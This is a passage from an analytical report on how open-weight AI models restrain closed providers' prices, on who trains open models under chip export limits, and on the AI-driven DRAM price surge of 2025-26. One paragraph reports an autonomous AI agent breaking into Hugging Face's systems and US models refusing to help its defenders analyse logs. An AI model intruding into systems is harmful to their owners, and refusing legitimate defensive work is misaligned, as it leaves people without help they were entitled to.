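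Suppose hardware makes up half of what K3's host charges, and hardware costs rise by 50%. If the host passes on the increase, the price of the job rises to $7.50.

| Per job | Before | Hardware 50% dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 from a host | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Value of Sol's better work | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost of switching | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Most OpenAI can charge | $10.00 | $11.50 |
| Result at Sol's price of $11 | customer leaves | customer stays |

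OpenAI can now keep the customer without improving its model or cutting its price. If its own hardware costs also rise by $1.50 a job, it can pass on the increase but makes no extra profit. If its costs rise less, because it bought memory earlier under a long-term agreement or needs less hardware per job than the host does, it keeps some of the difference as profit.

The example also shows why more expensive home hardware may not matter. The customer compares OpenAI's price with that of the cheapest open option. If running K3 on the customer's own machines would cost $9 a job, the host's $6 price limits what OpenAI can charge, even if scarce memory raises the $9 to $12. The cost of running K3 at home limits OpenAI's price only for customers who won't use a host. For example, a law firm that trusts a large AI company's confidentiality terms but not a small host's would lose bargaining power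 when workstations get more expensive.

The ceiling differs by customer. Someone whose mistakes are expensive might value the better model at $30 a job, in which case a cheap alternative restrains the provider very little. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand, and that closed providers kept their pricing power for critical work. The study came out in January, before open models improved substantially over the summer, so the effect may be weaker now.

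### What the price cuts show

On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.435 and $0.87, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. The cut made Luna cheaper than DeepSeek's model for tasks that read more than about 1.4 tokens for each one written, as agents' tasks do. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's model at Luna's old price. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes both companies as fighting to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese models.

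All of this happened while memory was getting more expensive, which is strong evidence that the shortage hasn't removed the pressure on closed providers, but weaker evidence that the pressure comes from open models. Woolf also sees a clear tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, which released cheaper models on the same day in September, and Anthropic said its new model took less computing to run. Open models, this rivalry and lower computing needs could each lower prices.

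DeepSeek raised its prices in August, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise by an open developer, with output prices going up between 2.3 and 4.6 times. If open models had been setting the price of small closed ones, OpenAI could then have put Luna's price back up. Instead, Luna's successor came out in September at less than half the price, $0.10 and $0.50. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later at $2 and $10, would do the job in the example for $4, less than at Kimi K3's launch price. At these prices, the open model no longer limits what closed companies charge, and competition between those companies probably matters more.

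Open models could still limit what closed companies charge. Alderson thinks a very large number of customers would leave if the closed companies all raised their prices fivefold, and that this makes it hard for them to collude, even tacitly. He compares open models to generic drugs, which push drug companies to price old treatments near the generic and earn their money on new ones. Recent pricing fits this comparison. Luna's price fell by about 90% in three months, while the largest models, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, stayed at $10 and $50. But some drug companies keep the price of a branded drug high after generics arrive and sell to the patients who stay loyal.

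### Thompson's reply to the hosting argument

In Stratechery's July article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson argues that people confuse the cost of making a model with the cost of running it. Downloading Kimi K3 is free, but answering questions with it takes hardware and power every time. K3 reportedly uses many more tokens than Sol to reach the same answer. If it wrote twice as much in the example above, the job would cost $9 instead of $6 and the ceiling would rise to $13.

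He then suggests the closed companies probably have among the lowest costs for a given quality of answer. They charge far more than that because they cannot get enough computing power to meet demand. Their high prices create a "price umbrella" that lets everyone else look cheap without being efficient. When supply catches up, the closed companies can cut their prices and still make money, while the hosts cannot.

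Thompson imagines three suppliers who can each make ten units of the same product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers who want 25 units at $20. The price settles at $20. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $10 a unit, the next makes $5, and the last makes nothing and eventually goes bankrupt.

This explains well who makes money, but the supplier that earns no profit sets the price. If scarce memory raises that supplier's cost to $24 per unit, and buyers still want more than 20 units at that price, the price rises to $24 and the two cheaper suppliers each earn $4 more per unit. So hosting open models can be a poor business, as Thompson argues, and still lower the price customers pay.

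Thompson's strongest point may be that closed companies can compete on something other than the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) similarly argues that open models currently put pressure mainly on the model itself, and much less on the services that companies sell around it. A firm that has built its work around Codex will find it harder to switch models than one that uses a neutral tool, where switching takes a click. The newsletter Interconnects expects closed companies to delay releasing their best models to outside developers, partly to save capacity for more profitable uses. Customers would then have to buy the whole product to get the best model, and a cheap open model would be a poorer substitute.

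The hosting argument therefore works only if switching stays easy and several hosts can get accelerators on tolerable terms. Someone also has to keep paying to train open models nearly as good as the closed ones. According to Mozilla, open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue.

### Price discipline and independence

People want more from open models than a low price. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Price competition would not have helped those customers. In *Mozilla President*, Mark Surman (2026) cites the episode as a reason for countries and companies to own the technology they build on.

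A host is good at providing price discipline, meaning that a closed provider cannot charge too much. It only partly provides independence, which would mean that nobody can take the model away, read what passes through it or change it.

| Risk | Open model from a host | Own copy on own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Provider raises its price | Customer can move to another host | Only electricity and upkeep can get dearer |
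| Provider cuts the customer off | Customer can move, if another host will accept them | Model keeps working |
| Outsiders see the data | Host can see it | Data stays in the building |
| Model changes or disappears | Host can change how it runs the model, or drop it | Model stays as the owner downloaded it |

Two hosts that sell an open model under the same name may not sell exactly the same thing, which makes the risk of a changed model easy to overlook. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that hosts of one model can differ in quality, speed and availability, and that the differences drift over time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the official price but varied much more in speed, and also differed in how much text they let the model handle at once. Price competition alone doesn't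 protect a customer who needs the same behaviour next month.

This summer, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The US models its security team tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own infrastructure to go through more than 17,000 log entries. It later advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving their systems. Thompson recounts the incident and treats it as the one good reason to worry about Chinese models, but his economic objections don't address the need for independence that it shows.

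The shortage weakens the independence that open models offer more than it weakens their pressure on prices. Hosts can spread the cost of expensive hardware over thousands of customers, but the owner of a standby machine pays the full price of the memory, even though the machine may sit idle for months. A large company will probably still buy one. A small clinic or local newspaper may decide that the risk of losing access is too remote to justify $6,000, and it cannot easily buy a machine on the day the service becomes unavailable.

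If open models force OpenAI to cut its price, all its users gain, including those who have never heard of open models. But a local copy protects only the people who have it. A shortage that makes workstations unaffordable but leaves hosts in business could therefore keep AI cheap for most people while making it easier to cut them off.

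## The argument that open models depend on a few companies anyway

Hosting companies and people who run models on their own workstations both rely on the few companies that can afford to train good new models and choose to publish them. Some critics therefore think that open weights spread the use of AI but do little to spread power over it. If they are right, the price of a workstation matters less than whether the companies that train the models can get enough chips.

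### What publishing the weights leaves out

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed* (Nature, 2024). They argue that supposedly open AI systems are often closed in substance and that openness alone doesn't make power less concentrated, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it. According to *Open, to What End?* (2026), a paper on search engines, they also want developers to open up the computing power and labour behind a model.

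Training a large model takes data, skilled staff and many accelerators, and a company that publishes the weights keeps all of these. Anyone can then run, adapt and share the model, but the company alone decides whether to make a successor and whether to publish it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls this "infrastructural power", meaning control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions.

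The advantage can also reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more hardware. The costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead, so a long shortage would strengthen the loop.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) disagrees, arguing that open weights do spread the capacity to develop and govern AI because they lower the barriers to entry and let more people evaluate and adapt models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives this some support, citing a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. But if Alibaba stopped publishing open models, the developers of those derivatives would have to stay with its last open release or start again from another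 company's.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from an analysis of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025, developers outside the top twenty had more than half, even when the researchers credited each adapted model to the maker of the original. This apparent spread of power is weak evidence about who can train a rival to Claude or GPT, because a download of a tiny image classifier counts as much as a download of a trillion-parameter chatbot. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new consolidation.

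### Weights without the recipe

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled outsider to build a similar model. This supports Widder and colleagues' argument. Developers used to share more. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. Some developers have reasons other than secrecy for withholding data, such as privacy and copyright.

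Lambert's *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, published in Interconnects, compares open weights to one version of a program, and a full recipe to a process that any company can modify and rerun to get a new model. By that comparison, someone with only the weights can patch that version but not rebuild it.

The recipe would not be enough, though. Lambert also says in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that the cost of training a relevant model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. A university with the complete recipe for Kimi K3 still couldn't afford to follow it. Widder and colleagues' demand for open computing power is therefore more important than their critics sometimes allow, and also much harder to meet.

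Public bodies have trained open models on a smaller scale. Mozilla notes that a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* proposes combining open weights with collective control of the data and computing behind them, and cites BLOOM, a model that a large community of researchers released in 2022, as the closest existing example. Neither model competes with the leading ones.

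### Who makes the leading models, and why

Lambert lists eighteen key open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Meta made four of the first seven and none of the last seven. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), made six of the last seven, and OpenAI made the other. The list is one person's selection, and it ends before Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. But it suggests that only a few companies matter at any one time, as Widder and colleagues argued, and that those companies can be replaced quite quickly.

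The makers have different reasons for giving models away. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when many companies run their own models. Lambert writes that Nvidia is reportedly spending $26 billion on open models. Alibaba hopes that free models will attract developers who then rent its computers, as The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* explains. Amazon also rents out computers and probably has a similar motive. Meta earns its money elsewhere, so it loses little by giving away a strong model, which hurts rivals that depend on selling tokens.

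Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no such business to fall back on. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts their combined annual revenue at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights help them find customers abroad, such as the legal AI company Harvey, and investors cover their losses. DeepSeek was planning to spend about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) within half a year and raise as much again. Licences that require large hosts to pay are an attempt to earn income from the models' popularity.

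*Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blog essay by an author who wants open models to last, argues that all of these motives depend on circumstances. It attributes today's releases to heavy investment in AI, the prestige of openness, light regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. A company that took the lead would probably stop publishing its models. The essay's main example is Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Meta first released Muse Spark as a closed model, then returned to open weights in October with Muse Spark Open, which shows that a company can change its mind in either direction.

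Lambert expects many companies to keep publishing small models, but fewer and fewer to publish models close to the best. He proposes a consortium in which each member would pay perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of training. He helped build the fully open Olmo models at the non-profit Ai2, so he has long had an interest in funding for such work. He admits that he instinctively expects consortia to fail, because training requires close coordination and a single vision.

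### When a maker stops publishing

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model is available only through Alibaba's own services (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller versions soon, and *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) implies that users will be able to download them.

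Alibaba had earlier kept its most capable Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models closed while giving away weaker ones, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes. It then opened the flagship Qwen3.8-Max in August and kept the next one closed three months later. A business that planned around open Qwen flagships would have had to revise its plans twice in a year, with no say in either change.

The November decision has done limited practical damage so far. Anyone who has Qwen3.8-Max can keep it, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 is a good open alternative. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, while Qwen4-Max scored 48.5. On another coding test, Qwen4-Max did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5.

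Alibaba also still puts pressure on prices. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, so the job in the earlier pricing example would cost $2.40, compared with $4 on GPT-6.1 Sol. But customers can no longer move Qwen4-Max to another host or run it themselves, which matters most when a supplier refuses service.

A single company's withdrawal does little harm while others keep publishing open models. The danger is that several withdraw for the same reason. Most of the leading ones come from China, so a chip shortage there could affect Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba at once.

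### Chip limits on the makers

The United States restricts sales to China of accelerators and the HBM they contain. Since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for accelerators with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and a limited arithmetic speed, according to the trade site Forkast. Nvidia's H100, at 3,350 GB/s, falls below the bandwidth limit, while the newer B300, at 8,000 GB/s, exceeds it. Sellers must also accept caps on shipments and reviews by independent laboratories.

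Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026), Venkat Somala and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate what both companies will produce in 2026, counting computing power in units of one H100:

*Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = about 0.9 million H100s*

*Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = about 23 million H100s*

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main obstacle this year, and its breakdown of Huawei's production shows that few of the chips contain HBM made in China.

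| Memory in Huawei's 2026 accelerators | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, used instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms built up most of their stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

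These estimates have wide margins of error, and they describe Huawei's factories, which are only one source of computing power for Chinese developers. Other Chinese companies make accelerators, and developers also use Nvidia chips, including some they rent abroad. Huawei's chips are also more competitive for running models than for training them. If its most advanced current chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it delivers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. A developer could serve customers on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

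### Are Chinese developers short of computing power for training?

The clearest sign of a shortage is that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July because demand had outrun its computing power (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Such a pause shows that serving users and training models compete for the same machines. But export controls aren't necessarily to blame, since OpenAI did much the same with its most expensive plan in September.

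The evidence on training is more direct. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish. Chinese developers have since had more success with local chips. In June 2026, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* listed five models they had trained on such chips and said that more developers were trying them for the early stages of training. But Epoch AI says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

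According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot also expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computers abroad after new US chip restrictions in November. This is the worst case, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in opposing the restrictions, but the forecast is the only evidence that quantifies how a lack of chips affects open models.

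Chinese developers may at the same time lose access to distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated methods for distilling American models, used partly to make up for scarce chips. American AI companies are now cracking down on the practice, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats this and the new chip rules as a joint threat to the Chinese companies. If distillation explains much of their progress, then the open models that are meant to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic have partly depended on those two companies, which would strongly support Widder and colleagues' argument.

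It is unclear how much this explains. Huxiu says that Moonshot moved away from distillation with Kimi K3 and instead built a much larger model, with about 3 trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Z.ai are building data centres that will each draw around a gigawatt. Companies badly short of chips could hardly have done this. Cloutier and colleagues also found that open models were catching up faster in each era of AI. Chip limits had probably slowed but not stopped Chinese developers by the autumn, and the November restrictions are too recent to have affected any finished model.

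If Chinese companies fall behind, the open-model makers with the most secure hardware are Nvidia, Amazon and Meta. Their open models could still hold down OpenAI's prices, and customers could still move them between hosts. But Amazon's models would do little to limit Amazon's power as a cloud company. Lambert thinks Nvidia might pull back from open models if its models competed too well with its biggest customers or if it decided to keep the best ones for itself.

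### What a release leaves behind

The best reply to Widder and colleagues is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says there is no way to withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer gives up on release, including the power to monitor use, revoke access and discontinue the model. Both treat this as a danger, and the second uses it to argue against opening the most capable systems. For someone who fears being cut off by a company or government, this permanence is the main attraction. Alibaba can refuse to publish Qwen4-Max but cannot withdraw Qwen3.8-Max, so each release sets a lasting minimum for the alternatives.

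That minimum ages quickly compared with the best closed models. METR, a research organisation, measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates that closed models double that length every 5.5 months, and that they are about 1.74 times ahead of open ones, a lag of some four months. If the trend continued and no newer open model appeared, the gap would grow like this:

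*gap = 1.74 × 2^(months since release ÷ 5.5)*

| Time since the last open release | Closed models' task length, compared with the open model's |
|---|---|
| At release | 1.7 times as long |
| 6 months | 3.7 times |
| 1 year | 7.9 times |
| 2 years | 36 times |

The two-year figure is a long extrapolation from a rough fit, so it is best read as "very far behind". The table also shows that if Moonshot were the only maker left and its forecast held, customers would be using a model 7.9 times behind, instead of 3.7, just before a new one arrived.

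An old model may still be good enough for routine work such as summarising a clinic's letters. Longpre and colleagues note that better or more efficient versions typically appear well within a year, but Lambert says many companies still use workflows built on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

The minimum also depends on what people can afford to run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes of memory, so unless a host offers it, the lasting alternative to a closed service for most people is a much smaller model.

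### What would settle the matter

Widder and colleagues agree with their critics on most of the facts, including that few companies can train a leading model and that downloaded copies survive. They disagree about whether new makers will replace those that stop releasing open models, and how soon.

The next year or so should provide good evidence about this argument. If Moonshot's next major release takes twelve months and no other company fills the gap, the critics of open models will have been right that the supply depends on a few firms' access to chips. If Alibaba keeps its flagships closed and an open model from elsewhere stays within a few months of the best, that will count heavily against their argument. If Nvidia or Amazon supplies the replacement, that would only partly answer the critics, because it would protect customers from OpenAI and Anthropic but leave them dependent on companies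 at least as large.

Each new open model also needs funding, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek now rely on investors who will eventually want a return. If licence fees from hosts, or a consortium like Lambert's, covered the cost of a model close to the best, companies would have a reason to keep publishing their models even after they caught up, but nobody has yet shown that either can cover it.

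## How AI demand raises prices for ordinary buyers

Companies that train open models are short of accelerators, while people who would run those models at home or in an office face a shortage of memory for PCs, phones and graphics cards. Laptop buyers compete with Microsoft indirectly, because the same few factories supply both and fill Microsoft's orders first.

### Three makers and a nearly fixed number of wafers

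Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT has most of the rest.

DRAM makers cannot quickly make much more memory because cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where machines process wafers, take years to build. In the meantime, they can switch to newer processes that fit more memory on each wafer. In *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), TrendForce expected most of 2026's growth in output to come from this switch, with the number of wafers hardly rising.

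If the number of wafers barely changes, making more of one kind of memory means making less of another. Rabii estimated that each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Burch's figures for the wafers that go into a GB200 board imply a ratio closer to two to one, so three may be too high.

In an invented example, a memory maker has 100 wafers, each of which can yield either 2,400 GB of ordinary DRAM or 800 GB of HBM. It moves 20 of them away from phones and PCs, putting ten into HBM and ten into server memory.

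| Use | Wafers before | Wafers after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 10 | 20 | 8,000 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Servers | 30 | 40 | 72,000 GB | 96,000 GB |
| Phones, PCs and everything else | 60 | 40 | 144,000 GB | 96,000 GB |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 224,000 GB | 208,000 GB |

Total memory output falls by only 7%, but the supply for phones and PCs falls by a third. Every phone and laptop needs memory, so the price has to rise a lot before enough buyers settle for less or decide not to buy.

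### Agents need ordinary server memory

The move to HBM was well under way before prices rose sharply. In May 2024 TrendForce expected one type of HBM to use 35% of the most advanced DRAM wafers by the end of that year. In December 2024 it still expected DRAM contract prices, which large buyers negotiate quarterly, to fall in early 2025. I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* lists both forecasts. So HBM alone cannot explain the surge that began in autumn 2025.

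Cloud companies also began buying a great deal of ordinary server memory. TrendForce attributes the price rally of late 2025 to these companies expanding their data centre build-outs from AI servers to general-purpose ones, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

AI agents are a large part of the reason AI demand raises prices for ordinary buyers. The model runs on accelerators such as GPUs, but an agent also opens files, searches databases and runs programs, and ordinary processors do that work using ordinary DRAM. According to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), AI data centres used to have four GPUs for each ordinary processor and now have two, and the ratio may fall towards one. Each processor in NVIDIA's newest racks comes with 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation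 and about as much as 190 basic laptops with 8 GB each.

Ordinary memory has also become more profitable than HBM. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory, would be more profitable than HBM in 2026. By mid-2026, HBM was selling for close to the same price per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). If a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM, it brings in about a third as much revenue at those prices. Rabii's explanation that makers favour HBM because it sells at premium prices was therefore out of date within months. Makers still produce HBM because they have promised it to customers, and Counterpoint's analysts, quoted by GamesBeat, expect its price to catch up next year.

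Desktop and server memory modules use much the same DDR5 chips, so PC makers now compete directly with cloud companies for them, which makes things worse for people who buy PCs.

### Who gets memory first

The large cloud companies increasingly buy memory through long-term agreements, which reserve supply for several years, often within a price range. In July 2026, Samsung said it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, Evertiq reports. The two figures measure different things, because Samsung was describing only its own plans and an agreement can reserve supply without capping the price.

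The ceilings apply only to the agreed quantities. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) predicted that from the third quarter, server memory prices would rise mainly for customers without agreements and for orders beyond the agreed quantities. That is roughly what happened. After signing their agreements, the North American cloud companies placed additional orders, which were the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

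PC makers are in a weaker position. Memory makers agreed to deliver set quantities to them in 2026, and in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), TrendForce expected them to do so. But these agreements don't protect PC makers from price increases, and the quantities may be too small. A PC maker that gets less than it needs has to buy the rest at a higher price, as TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) describes.

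| Buyer | What secures its supply | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud companies | Agreements of several years | Capped price on agreed quantities, market price on extra orders |
| PC makers | Quantities agreed for 2026 | Each quarter's new contract price, and more for any shortfall |
| Companies that build memory modules for shops | Quantities agreed for 2026, with low priority | Each quarter's new contract price, often above the average rise |
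| Small device makers and individual shoppers | Nothing | Whatever the market charges |

The cloud companies also pay high prices for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending this year. Their advantage is knowing that the memory will arrive and roughly what much of it will cost.

Buyers without agreements may be getting less and less DRAM. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if makers send more to customers with agreements and cut deliveries to everyone else, but that is a guess. The makers have little in reserve, with stocks of two to four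 weeks of supply according to 金融界's *DRAM涨价踩刹车！Q4涨幅从80%骤降至20%* (2026).

### The price record since 2025

TrendForce's early forecasts underestimated how much DRAM prices would rise. It first expected conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to go up by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It raised that forecast to 18–23% in late October and to 45–50% in November (TrendForce, 2025), and the last figure proved correct. In February 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the first-quarter forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%, and prices rose 93–98%.

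The table shows TrendForce's figures for contract prices. The index multiplies the quarterly rises together, starting from 100 in the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | DRAM price index | NAND flash | Total DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 145–150 | – | $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 280–297 | +55–60% (forecast) | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | 442–484 | +70–75% (forecast) | $155 billion |
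| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (estimate) | 500–571 | +10–15% (forecast) | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | 550–657 | +15–20% (forecast) | – |

By these figures, conventional DRAM costs about five and a half to six and a half times what it did in the summer of 2025. NAND flash prices started rising later. In September 2025 Samsung was planning to charge only 5–10% more for phone storage chips, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung Reportedly Plans Q4 Memory Price Hikes* (2025). But the increases over the four quarters of 2026 together multiply NAND prices by 3.3 to 3.9.

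The price of a gigabyte is rising at least as fast in dollars as it was when the shortage began, so headlines about slowing price increases can mislead. The percentage increases are smaller, but they apply to a much higher price. On the index, a 10–15% rise in the last quarter of 2026 adds 50 to 86 points, while the 45–50% rise a year earlier added 45 to 50.

Counterpoint's count gives a useful check, because it starts from what the makers sold. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments had grown only about 4%, TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports. If the 4% is also a comparison with the year before, the average price rose about 4.5 times:

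*4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5*

That is a little below TrendForce's figure of 5 to 5.7 times for the same period. The gap is expected because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, whose price rose much less.

### Why some reports show steeper rises

Many press reports this autumn gave larger numbers for 2026: about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Together these would triple the price:

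*1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 3.0*

TrendForce's own ranges for the same three quarters give a rise of only 2.0 to 2.2 times. Confusingly, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) also attributes the larger numbers to TrendForce, "citing" various reports. They probably came from TrendForce's news desk, which passes on other outlets' stories and operates separately from its researchers.

The two series nearly agree for the fourth quarter. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 10–15%, or 15–20% with HBM included, and the top of the second range matches the "about 20%" in the reports.

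The third quarter is harder, because including HBM makes TrendForce's estimate lower, at 8–13%. Long-term agreements explain part of the gap. Suppose half of all purchases had a ceiling and did not go up at all. The other buyers would then have to absorb the whole average rise of 13–18%:

*rise for buyers without a ceiling = average rise ÷ their share of purchases = 26–36%*

This is an upper limit, since ceilings usually allow some increase. It fits a report from one such buyer. TrendForce News' *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026) quotes the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules and drives, as saying that memory makers had told customers to expect price increases of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND flash. ADATA's memory stocks gain value when prices rise, so its chairman has some reason to talk prices up.

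A general price rise of 40% is very unlikely. Total DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% that quarter, so shipments would have had to fall by about 11% while makers were selling all they could produce. In the second quarter, conventional DRAM prices may have risen by more than TrendForce's 58–63%. Total DRAM revenue grew by 59.5% with only modest growth in shipments, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and that total includes HBM, whose price was falling.

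Buyers without a contract may face price increases closer to the reported threefold rise than to TrendForce's average, because that average includes the largest customers, who have negotiated price limits.

### PC memory

Jeff Geerling, a developer who writes about small computers, bought a 64 GB kit of DDR5 memory for $209 earlier in 2025. In December, he found the same kit at $650 (Geerling, 2025, *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All*). The shop price had tripled in a quarter when contract prices rose by about half. Shops can reprice their stock at once, and shoppers who expect a shortage buy early, so retail prices probably rose faster than contract prices.

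Retail prices can also move in the opposite direction from contract prices for a while. DDR5 prices in US and Chinese shops dropped in the spring of 2026 even as contract prices were heading for another large rise, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. The contract price matters more in the long run because it determines the cost of making the next batch of modules.

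According to Counterpoint, the average price of DRAM had reached $1.90 a gigabit, or $15.20 a gigabyte, by the third quarter of 2026. At that price, the chips for a 64 GB kit would cost about $970, before the costs of assembling and selling it. This estimate is probably too high for desktop memory, because the average includes a lot of expensive server memory.

Prices of complete PCs rise later, because makers first use up the parts they bought earlier. TrendForce expected contract prices for PC memory to more than double in the first quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly rise on record, and notebook prices to rise across the board from the third quarter. PC makers are still buying as much memory as they can because they expect even less supply next year.

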